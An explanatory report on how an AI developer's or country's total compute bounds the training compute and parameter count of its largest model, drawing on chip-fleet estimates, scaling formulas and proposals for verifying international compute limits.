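# Total compute as an upper bound on the largest AI model

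## Training compute, total compute and what "largest" means

An AI developer's total compute is the amount of calculation it performed, or could have performed, for all purposes in a given period. Training compute is the part used to make one model, so it cannot exceed the total. Analysts outside the industry use this limit to estimate how large a model a company or country could have built.

Outsiders need a method of this kind because developers publish little. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the first chapter of its yearly AI Index. Outsiders do have a rough idea of the hardware. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, estimates that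 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The H100 is an Nvidia processor designed for AI work. The size of a mixed fleet of chips in H100-equivalents is the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision kind.

These figures cover chips in use, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. To estimate the largest model that a fleet of roughly known size could have produced, an outsider needs several quantities that people often confuse with one another.

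### What happens in training

Most current AI models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions or more. It trains mostly on text, which software splits into tokens, each a word or part of a word. In the basic form of training, the model predicts the next token, and the software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

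A training run is one continuous process of this kind. Developers usually carry out many experiments before the final training run, which produces the finished model. They then run the model to answer users' requests, which is called inference. Inference also takes calculation, but it doesn't change the parameters.

Total compute includes research compute, which is used for experiments, generating data and training, and inference compute, which is used to run trained models. The largest-run share is the training compute of the largest run divided by a stated total.

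### Chips, speeds and amounts

All these amounts are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in one step. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts that step as two FLOP, as chip manufacturers usually do when they state speeds.

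A number of chips is a stock, FLOP per second is a rate, and FLOP over a period is an amount. Suppose a developer has 1,000 H100s. Each has a peak speed close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. Together they have a peak rate of about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so they could perform at most about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds).

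Real training runs fall well short of peak speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that goes to useful work. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for its database of models, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. At 40%, the 1,000 chips deliver about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP a day. A hundred chips would deliver the same amount in ten days. The number of chips therefore doesn't limit a model's training compute unless we also know how long they ran.

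Rates and amounts of compute are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPS" for the rate and "FLOPs" for the amount. Older papers often measure training compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit that sounds like a speed but is an amount. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 10²⁰ FLOP. A chip's speed also depends on the number format, and is typically about twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

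### Estimating the training compute of one model

For a model whose developer has published its size and its data, an analyst can skip the hardware and count operations directly. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the approximation that is now standard:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from two stages. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass computes how to change the parameters. It requires two calculations for each layer of the network, one for the layer's own parameters and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. Each takes about as much computation as the layer's forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6 per parameter per token.

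Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, had 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The 1,000 H100s in the example above would need about 17 days to perform that many operations.

The formula fits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are sparse and use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count. If the developer passes the same data through the model more than once, each pass counts. Very long texts add computation that the formula leaves out, because the model relates each token to the others in the text, but this omission is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count, a gap of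 about 6%. Across 23 models, their estimates from the formula and from hardware differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That error is tolerable because the comparisons of interest are often between amounts ten times apart.

### Three meanings of "largest"

People call a model the largest when it took the most training compute, when it has the most parameters, or when it is the most capable. These measures can rank models differently. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) examines how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data. It compares Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, with Chinchilla, which was trained with the same compute but had a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data. The paper reports that Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks, and better than Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530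 billion parameters.

The upper bound applies to training compute but not to parameter count, because a developer can always give a model more parameters and train it on less text. The 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Chinchilla could also train a model with 700 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens, though that would probably be a poor use of the compute.

An analyst who wants a parameter count can still get a plausible one by assuming a ratio of tokens to parameters. The Chinchilla work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter for the best result from a given amount of compute. With D = 20N, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the formula becomes

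C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

and N is the square root of C/120. A dense model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute would then have about 2 trillion parameters. Developers often depart from the rule, however. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that some deliberately train a model on far more tokens than the ratio suggests, so as to end up with a smaller one that is cheap to run. The figures for Llama 3.1 405B imply about 15.6 trillion tokens, or nearly 40 per parameter. At 40 tokens per parameter the same 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP gives about 1.4 trillion parameters. The conversion depends on what developers choose to do, so its result is a guess about a typical model and gives no ceiling.

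The bound also doesn't determine which model is best. As of July 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 reached similar performance with about a fifth of the training compute.

### Why analysts use compute as an indicator

Compute does not determine capability on its own, but it is worth measuring partly because more of it has tended to produce better models, other things equal. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and found that the loss, a measure of error in predicting the next token, fell smoothly as parameters, data and compute grew. This scaling law was a power law. When they divided compute well between model size and data, the loss was proportional to compute raised to the power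 −0.05, so ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. Later work, including the Chinchilla study, changed the recommended division between parameters and data but still found that greater scale lowers the loss.

Epoch AI estimates that developers have increased the training compute of leading language models about fivefold a year since 2020. The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to classify models, presuming that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

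The other, practical reason is that outsiders can measure compute much more easily than the other inputs to AI development, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make compute convenient for governments to monitor and control: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and it comes from few suppliers. Later papers repeat this list, including *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), which also cautions that companies do not necessarily disclose, or even track, the exact compute that went into their models.

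Compute is detectable because large-scale AI work needs thousands of chips in one place, along with buildings, cooling and a large power supply. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling and storage. Power is one of the main ways outsiders estimate how much compute a company has. OpenAI has reported about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses such disclosures where it can.

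The paper uses "excludable" to mean that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost without taking it from its original owner, but a chip has finite throughput, so the capacity one actor uses is unavailable to others. An analyst can therefore treat compute as a quantity that a developer uses up, which matters for the upper bound as well as for export controls.

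The bound relies most directly on the fact that compute can be measured. Analysts can count chips, and manufacturers publish their speeds. Talent has no comparable measure. Citation counts, for instance, vary by field and favour older researchers, and a head count would be a poor guide to who has the better ideas.

Counting is easier because most of the relevant chips pass through a few companies, and analysts can track those companies' sales. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

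The first use that Sastry and colleagues proposed for these properties was to estimate actors' AI capabilities from public information about their compute. They thought this would usually give "a rough sense of which actors are compute-rich" but would be too coarse to be enough alone. Some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial sites, and most large ones house general-purpose computers rather than AI chips. Even at a confirmed AI data centre, outside observers cannot tell which models its owner or tenants are training.

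## Why total compute is an upper bound on the largest model

Outsiders who cannot see which models a data centre is training can still work out what its users could not have trained. The reasoning applies to a particular actor, such as a company or a country, over a stated period. It has three premises:

1. Amounts of compute are never negative, and the amounts that the actor spends on separate jobs add up to its total.
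2. All the computation that went into the model lies inside the counted total.
3. The count is complete, meaning that it includes everything the actor computed in the period.

Therefore the actor's largest training run took at most the total compute. In symbols, suppose the actor's jobs took c₁, c₂, …, cₙ FLOP and its total was T. Then

T = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

T includes the compute used by the largest training run and by all other jobs. The other jobs cannot use less than zero compute, so the largest run cannot use more than T.

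Premise 1 is arithmetic, as long as the analyst measures the total and each run in the same unit. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so an analyst who counted the total in 16-bit operations and a run in 8-bit operations could find a run larger than the total. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines the unit as either 16-bit equivalents or raw operations, whichever count is higher.

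Premises 2 and 3 are empirical, and either can be false. A company may have built its model on top of another developer's, or started the training run before the period began. Several companies may also have pooled their chips for one run, in which case the limit is the sum of their totals. The count may be incomplete because the actor has chips the analyst doesn't know about. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* mentions that developers can rent capacity in other jurisdictions and that smugglers can divert chips before they reach a monitored site.

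Premises 1 and 2 are enough to establish the conclusion for models that outsiders already know about. Premise 3 extends it to models the actor has kept secret, which are often the ones analysts worry about.

An overestimate of total compute makes the upper bound looser but leaves it true, while an underestimate can make it false. If a company performed 10²⁶ FLOP and an analyst estimated only 5 × 10²⁵, the company could have trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the supposed limit. An analyst should therefore use the high end of an estimate. For OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, that means Epoch AI's upper figure of 2.19 million H100-equivalents, not the central one of 1.74 million. There is still some chance that the true number was higher, and converting a number of chips into FLOP adds further error.

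### What the bound rules out

A company that performed at most 10²⁵ FLOP in a year cannot have carried out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that year. Sastry and colleagues point out that cloud providers could apply this reasoning to their customers. Providers often bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how much compute each customer uses, and this "can rule out the development of some systems" without the provider looking at the customer's code or data. But the limit covers only work done with that provider, so if a customer rents from several providers, none of them can see the customer's total.

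The inference goes in one direction only. A large total never shows that a large model exists. Suppose three companies each performed 10²⁶ FLOP last year:

- Company A put all of it into a single training run. Its largest run took 10²⁶ FLOP, exactly the bound.
- Company B made a thousand training runs of equal size. Each took 10²³ FLOP, so the bound is a thousand times too high.
- Company C trained nothing. It used its chips to answer users' requests with a model that another company had built, and to run climate simulations. Its largest run is zero.

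The bound holds for all three companies, and an outsider who knew only the total could not tell them apart. Knowing the number of runs would help a little, because the largest run is at least as large as the average. If Company B's thousand runs had differed in size, at least one would still have taken 10²³ FLOP or more. Without such information, the total sets no lower limit on the largest run. How far a real developer's largest model falls below the bound depends on how the developer divides its compute.

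### Reasoning backwards from a known model

If an actor is known to have done a training run of a certain size, its total compute was at least that large. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so xAI must have had access to at least that much compute during the training. It may have had far more, and the inference doesn't show who owned the chips.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring the chips used in large training runs, turned the backwards inference into a minimum number of chips. If a run takes H FLOP and lasts d days, and each chip can perform a FLOP per day, then

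number of chips ≥ H / (a × d)

Shavit assumed that every chip constantly runs at its peak speed. Real chips run slower, so the calculation gives the minimum number needed. At peak speed, training Chinchilla within a year would take at least 19 H100s. A 10-trillion-parameter model trained the same way would need about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or at least 412,000 H100s for a year. At 40% utilisation, it would need about a million.

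The formula can also be used to rule out actors with too little compute. For example, an actor with 100,000 H100s would need at least about four years to train the 10-trillion-parameter model, even at peak speed.

A known run and an estimate of total compute together give a range for the largest run. Suppose that xAI used at most 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total over some period that included Grok 4's training, which took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute used for Grok 4 was not available for anything else, so a separate, unannounced run could have taken at most 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or three times as much as Grok 4. xAI's largest run in that period would therefore lie between 5 × 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

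### A limit on the number of parameters

Total compute alone does not usefully limit a model's parameter count, because a developer can always add parameters and train on less text. In the extreme case, 10²⁸ FLOP could train a model with more than 10²⁷ parameters on a single token.

To get a useful limit, an analyst has to add a premise about the minimum amount of data per parameter. Suppose that developers always use at least r tokens for each parameter. A dense model with N parameters then needs at least 6 × N × rN FLOP, and so

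N ≤ √(C / 6r)

where C is the compute available. With r = 20, the Chinchilla rule of thumb, the compute needed is 120N². A total of 10²⁸ FLOP then allows about 9 trillion parameters, trained on about 180 trillion tokens. This agrees fairly well with Shavit's figure of 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 10 trillion parameters, which implies slightly more text per parameter.

The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens per parameter, so a quarter as many tokens per parameter allows twice as many parameters. The table shows the largest models that 10²⁸ FLOP allows under different assumptions. Its last column is for a sparse model that uses one-eighth of its parameters for each token.

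| Minimum tokens per active parameter | Dense model | Sparse model, one-eighth active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 trillion parameters | 327 trillion parameters |
| 5 | 18 trillion | 146 trillion |
| 20 | 9.1 trillion | 73 trillion |
| 60 | 5.3 trillion | 42 trillion |
| 100 | 4.1 trillion | 33 trillion |

The added premise, that developers train on at least 20 tokens per parameter, is a judgement about how they behave. It rests on the Chinchilla finding that too little data per parameter wastes compute, which developers have not always known. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on little more than one token for each. An analyst who knew its training compute and assumed at least 20 tokens per parameter would have concluded that it had at most about 70 billion parameters, a quarter of the true number.

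Sparse models weaken the limit further. Only active parameters enter the formula, so compute limits their number but not the total. If a model uses one-eighth of its parameters for each token, its total can be eight times what the formula allows for a dense model. The formula sets no minimum for this fraction. Chip memory also limits the total, because the chips have to hold all the parameters, but that is a separate constraint. An upper bound on total parameters therefore needs two assumptions besides the compute figure: a minimum number of tokens per active parameter and a minimum fraction of parameters that are active.

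### Estimating what states can build

Sastry and colleagues apply the reasoning to countries as well as companies. They suggest governments could use information about computing infrastructure, including satellite images of data centres, to estimate other states' AI capabilities and check compliance with future agreements. They also propose combining this information with trends in compute and algorithms to forecast which actors will matter in coming years.

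Public information gives only a rough estimate of total compute, and Sastry and colleagues discuss ways for governments to get a better one. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report the location and total computing power of their large clusters. Another option is an international registry of AI chips, in which makers and sellers would record each transfer. Both would improve the estimate without revealing what the chips were doing. Sastry and colleagues also warn that compute, though a good rough proxy for the risks of general-purpose systems, is a poor one for some narrow capabilities.

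### Turning a limit on chips into a limit on training

Several proposals for international agreements rely on the bound more directly. They would limit how much hardware an actor can use without supervision, so that the actor cannot do enough computation for a prohibited training run.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also require any chip cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity to be in a declared, monitored facility. Using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a permitted, unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the monitoring threshold, but would find it impractical to reach the prohibited level.

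The 16 H100s could still exceed 10²⁴ FLOP if they ran for longer than two years, because a limit on chips restricts only speed. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes looser limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one. A cluster working at the permitted speed would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days, so the speed limit alone would not prevent a prohibited training run. The proposal would also require the hardware's custodians to report the total computation performed on it.

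Inspectors can tighten the bound by subtracting work they have checked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, calls this "compute accounting". Suppose a data centre could have performed at most 10²⁶ FLOP over some months, and inspectors confirm that 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP went to answering users' requests and permitted training. Any hidden training run there used at most the remaining 10²⁵ FLOP.

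Inspectors can confirm what some chips were doing by rerunning part of the declared work. They can also show that certain chips could not have taken part in a large run, for example because the connections between them are too slow. This second kind of evidence holds even if the developer's declaration is dishonest. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a developer could declare repeated operations that never happened and use the time for something else. Slow connections would still prevent a large joint run.

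### The problem of uncounted chips

Most of the difficulty in these proposals lies in showing that the count is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides the task into two parts. Inspectors must account for all large-scale use of the data centres they know about, for instance by comparing declared work with the total estimated from power meter readings. They must also establish that no actor is hiding data centres, or large collections of chips spread over many places.

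An actor could pass both checks and still break the rule by taking slightly less than the permitted amount of compute from a declared data centre, taking a similar amount from a hidden one, and combining them in one run. Baker and colleagues suggest a margin to prevent this, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the limit that the agreement is meant to enforce. Two amounts below that threshold cannot add up to more than the limit.

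In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how much hardware could be missing from a worldwide count. They start from Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million. They treat this number as an "approximate bound" on the largest hidden cluster, by the same argument that applies to total compute, because a hidden cluster cannot contain more chips than are unaccounted for.

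The bound is too loose to offer much assurance. If the missing chips were as fast as H100s, a million of them running for 100 days at 40% utilisation would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. A cluster of that size could exceed all four limits, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

It would be very hard to hide a million chips in one place, so physical searches can lower the figure. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to conceal them. They think facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could stay hidden if they were actively concealed. On the same assumptions about time and utilisation, 10,000 H100s would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is enough to break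 the two stricter bans, at 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, but not the two at 10²⁷.

Shavit reaches a similar conclusion about monitoring in general. Companies have already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the monitoring scheme needs, and governments may not be able to find them all. Inspectors can therefore reliably detect only training runs too large for these chips to have performed, since any smaller run could have taken place on unmonitored hardware.

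### Why fixed limits become less useful

Even with a complete count, we would not know whether a limit on compute achieves its purpose. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they use compute as a substitute. They describe their numerical thresholds as guesses that need further study.

Research has found that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today with about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in nine days. The draft treaty therefore restricts both training and research on more efficient training methods. The drafters acknowledge that a new approach to AI that needed far fewer chips would make enforcement much harder.

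Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could maintain a fixed compute limit indefinitely, because chips are also becoming faster and more numerous. They suggest using verification to monitor the most advanced models, to give governments time to prepare defences before the same capabilities become cheap enough for many others to build.

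## From a count of chips to the largest possible training run

Analysts use chip sales, electrical power, cloud spending, and surveys of data centres to estimate how many chips a developer has. Each method can miss chips, which can make the upper bound too low.

### Counting the chips

Sales data give the broadest estimate of how many chips Nvidia has sold. Epoch AI takes the company's quarterly revenue from AI hardware, splits it among the chip models on sale at the time, and divides each share by that model's estimated price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, not counting China. The revenue method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low, and an undercount could make the upper bound on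 training compute too low as well.

The method also leaves out some hardware, including gaming chips, which some AI practitioners use, and anything Nvidia sold before 2022. But many chips that companies have bought are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales by all makers at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

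Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases its estimate of OpenAI's chips mainly on power capacity, which OpenAI disclosed was about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's conversion from power to chips, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 system needs about 2,090 watts but has 2.53 times the peak speed of an H100. The 1.9 gigawatts would support 1.3 million H100-equivalents if OpenAI used only H100s, and 2.3 million if it used only GB200s. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales mix, and arrives at 1.74 million.

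OpenAI's figure probably covers computing equipment alone, but it might include cooling and other overheads, in which case there were fewer chips. It probably excludes the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which Epoch AI thinks might add around 25%. OpenAI doesn't control those chips and can't switch them to training, so leaving them out does little to weaken a bound on its training runs.

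For companies that rent chips, analysts can also start from spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI uses this figure and the price of a chip-hour to estimate that OpenAI had 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, close to the estimate based on power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with estimates of about 506,000 from spending and 385,000 from power. A yearly bill doesn't show how many chips a company had on the last day of the year, so the analyst has to assume how quickly spending grew. Prices also vary between contracts.

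Anthropic's power capacity and spending suggest different amounts of compute. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. It may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it, since it relies heavily on chips that Amazon and Google design. Epoch AI bases its estimate of Anthropic's compute mainly on the memo, with a wide margin of error because the figure comes from a competitor.

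The remaining method is to find the data centres. Researchers at Epoch AI search satellite images for cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations, and read the permits that builders file with local authorities. The number and size of the cooling fans show roughly how much heat the building can remove. The researchers use this to estimate the power of the computing equipment, then use the power to estimate the number of chips. They expect a power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

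Surveys work well for a developer that keeps its chips in a few known places. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the clearest example. At the end of 2025, it had about 554,000 H100-equivalents at its two Colossus sites near Memphis, and Epoch AI estimates that it had between 30,000 and 120,000 more elsewhere, mostly rented.

Surveys are much less reliable for counting all AI compute. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its survey covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. An earlier dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered an estimated 10 to 20% as of March 2025. Researchers can easily overlook data centres below 100 megawatts, and Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without any cooling fans visible from above. Even when researchers measure a building well, they may not know which company uses it.

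### Smuggled and undisclosed chips

Analysts can also use trade records to estimate a country's total. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Smuggling distorts such figures. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that from April 2024 to June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap fits the pattern of known smuggling cases, though it doesn't prove that anyone diverted chips.

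A world total based on sales includes smuggled chips, because the manufacturer recorded the sale, but the analyst credits them to the wrong country or company. This makes the total for the real user too low, and with it the upper bound on that user's largest training run. Hopper chips cost about $25,000 each on average, so $3 billion would buy 120,000 of them. That is under 1% of the world's stock, but it could be a large addition to a small developer's known fleet.

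Undisclosed production, by contrast, can also make the world total too low. For example, Epoch AI has no sales figures for the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, so it combines outside analysts' estimates. In either case, whoever calculates the bound can first add an allowance for missing chips.

### Owned compute and used compute

Many of the companies that train the largest models own few chips, and the companies that own the most chips use many of them for other purposes. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) therefore keeps ownership separate from use. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own close to no chips, so a bound based on ownership would be far below the compute used to train their existing models.

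By contrast, a count of the chips Google owns overstates how many its AI lab, Google DeepMind, uses. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, probably more than any other company. Epoch AI estimates that about 69% of them, or 3.4 million, were installed and running. According to Google's chief financial officer, about half of the company's AI compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind accounts for about 35% of the cloud half, where business customers use its Gemini models, and 57% of the other half. That comes to 46% of the working chips, or 1.58 million.

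Meta Superintelligence Labs also has only part of its company's chips. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, but it used many of them to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that the lab had about half of the chips that were running, plus a small amount of rented capacity.

The right total depends on whether the bound is for DeepMind or for Google as a whole. DeepMind's estimated allocation of 1.58 million H100-equivalents limits what the lab could train with that allocation. Google's managers could have given it more, so a bound for Google should start from all 3.4 million working H100-equivalents and subtract only those Google could not take back from paying customers.

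Chips can also change users. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Since then, those chips have counted toward Anthropic's total rather than SpaceXAI's, although SpaceX still owns them.

### Estimates for five developers

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents.

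| Developer | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 |

The SpaceXAI figures come from Epoch AI's method notes. The announcement Epoch AI published with the data gave a slightly lower estimate of 615,000, with an interval from 551,000 to 700,000.

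By Epoch AI's estimates, a bound calculated from the median chip count would be based on too few chips about half the time. For a bound calculated from the top of the 90% interval, the chance is 5%. If the errors in the five developers' estimates were independent, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one developer had more chips than the top of its interval.

Using the top of the interval also changes the order of the labs. OpenAI has the highest median, but DeepMind's interval has the highest top, because analysts know less about how Google divides its chips. DeepMind therefore gets a looser bound than OpenAI even though it probably had fewer chips.

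The intervals don't cover every possible error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that they come from Monte Carlo models, which draw many random values for each uncertain input, such as the power used per chip, and calculate a result for each combination. Each interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those results. Some of the inputs are partly guesswork, and the intervals don't account for any source of chips that nobody thought to include.

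### Converting chips into FLOP

To convert a number of chips into an amount of computation, the analyst multiplies four quantities:

total compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

OpenAI's fleet grew so quickly in 2025 that the first quantity needs some care. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the start of the year to 1,743,000 at the end. If growth was smoothly exponential, the average over the year was

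(1,743,000 − 386,000) / ln(1,743,000 / 386,000) ≈ 900,000

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds. With an assumed utilisation of 35%, OpenAI's total compute in 2025 was

900,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 31.5 million ≈ 9.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP

or about 10²⁸. This is a central estimate and not yet an upper bound, since each of the quantities in it could have been higher.

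The 35% has to cover idle time as well as the speed lost during training, because Epoch AI counts all the chips available to a developer, even idle ones. Large AI data centres typically use an average of 60 to 80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI. No real fleet comes close to 100% utilisation, but assuming 100% gives a bound of about 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP that doesn't depend on OpenAI's engineering.

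If the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, both totals double, to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 35% utilisation and 5.6 × 10²⁸ at 100%. Erben and colleagues treated 16-bit as the usual training format, but Epoch AI believes most leading developers now train in 8-bit, so an upper bound should use the doubled figure.

The size of the fleet is uncertain too. Using the upper end of the interval for both the start and the end of the year, 485,000 and 2,185,000, raises the average to about 1.13 million. With 8-bit arithmetic and full utilisation, the total is about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, seven times the central estimate.

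OpenAI may also have received its new chips earlier in the year than smooth growth implies. Its cloud bill gives a rough check because it covers the whole year. An average of 900,000 H100-equivalents running for 8,760 hours is about 7.9 billion chip-hours, so the $16.3 billion bill works out at a plausible $2.07 or so per hour. But a survey from August 2025 found prices equivalent to $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent hour, and at those rates the same money would have paid for an average of 1.2 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Applying the year-end fleet to the entire year avoids assumptions about timing, provided that the fleet never shrank. At 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that gives about 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

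### How long a single run can last

A developer can't put a whole year's compute into one model unless the run lasts all year, and most runs are much shorter. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 72 days, and outsiders believe OpenAI trained GPT-4 in about 100, according to Epoch AI. Running OpenAI's entire end-2025 fleet for 90 days, again at 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, would produce about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Ninety days is only a quarter of a year, but this total is a little less than half of the central estimate for 2025 because the fleet at the end of the year was almost twice its average size.

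There is an economic reason not to train for years. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer that wants a finished model by a fixed date and has a fixed budget. If it starts early, it has more time to train. If it waits, it can buy better chips and use better training methods. Suppose that these improvements together raise what each dollar achieves at a continuous rate of g per year. A run that starts at time S and ends at time T then achieves an amount proportional to

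e^(gS) × (T − S)

This is largest when T − S = 1/g, so the best length for a run depends only on how fast chips and methods are improving.

Epoch AI has more recently estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year. The rate g is therefore ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 per year, and 1/g is about 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

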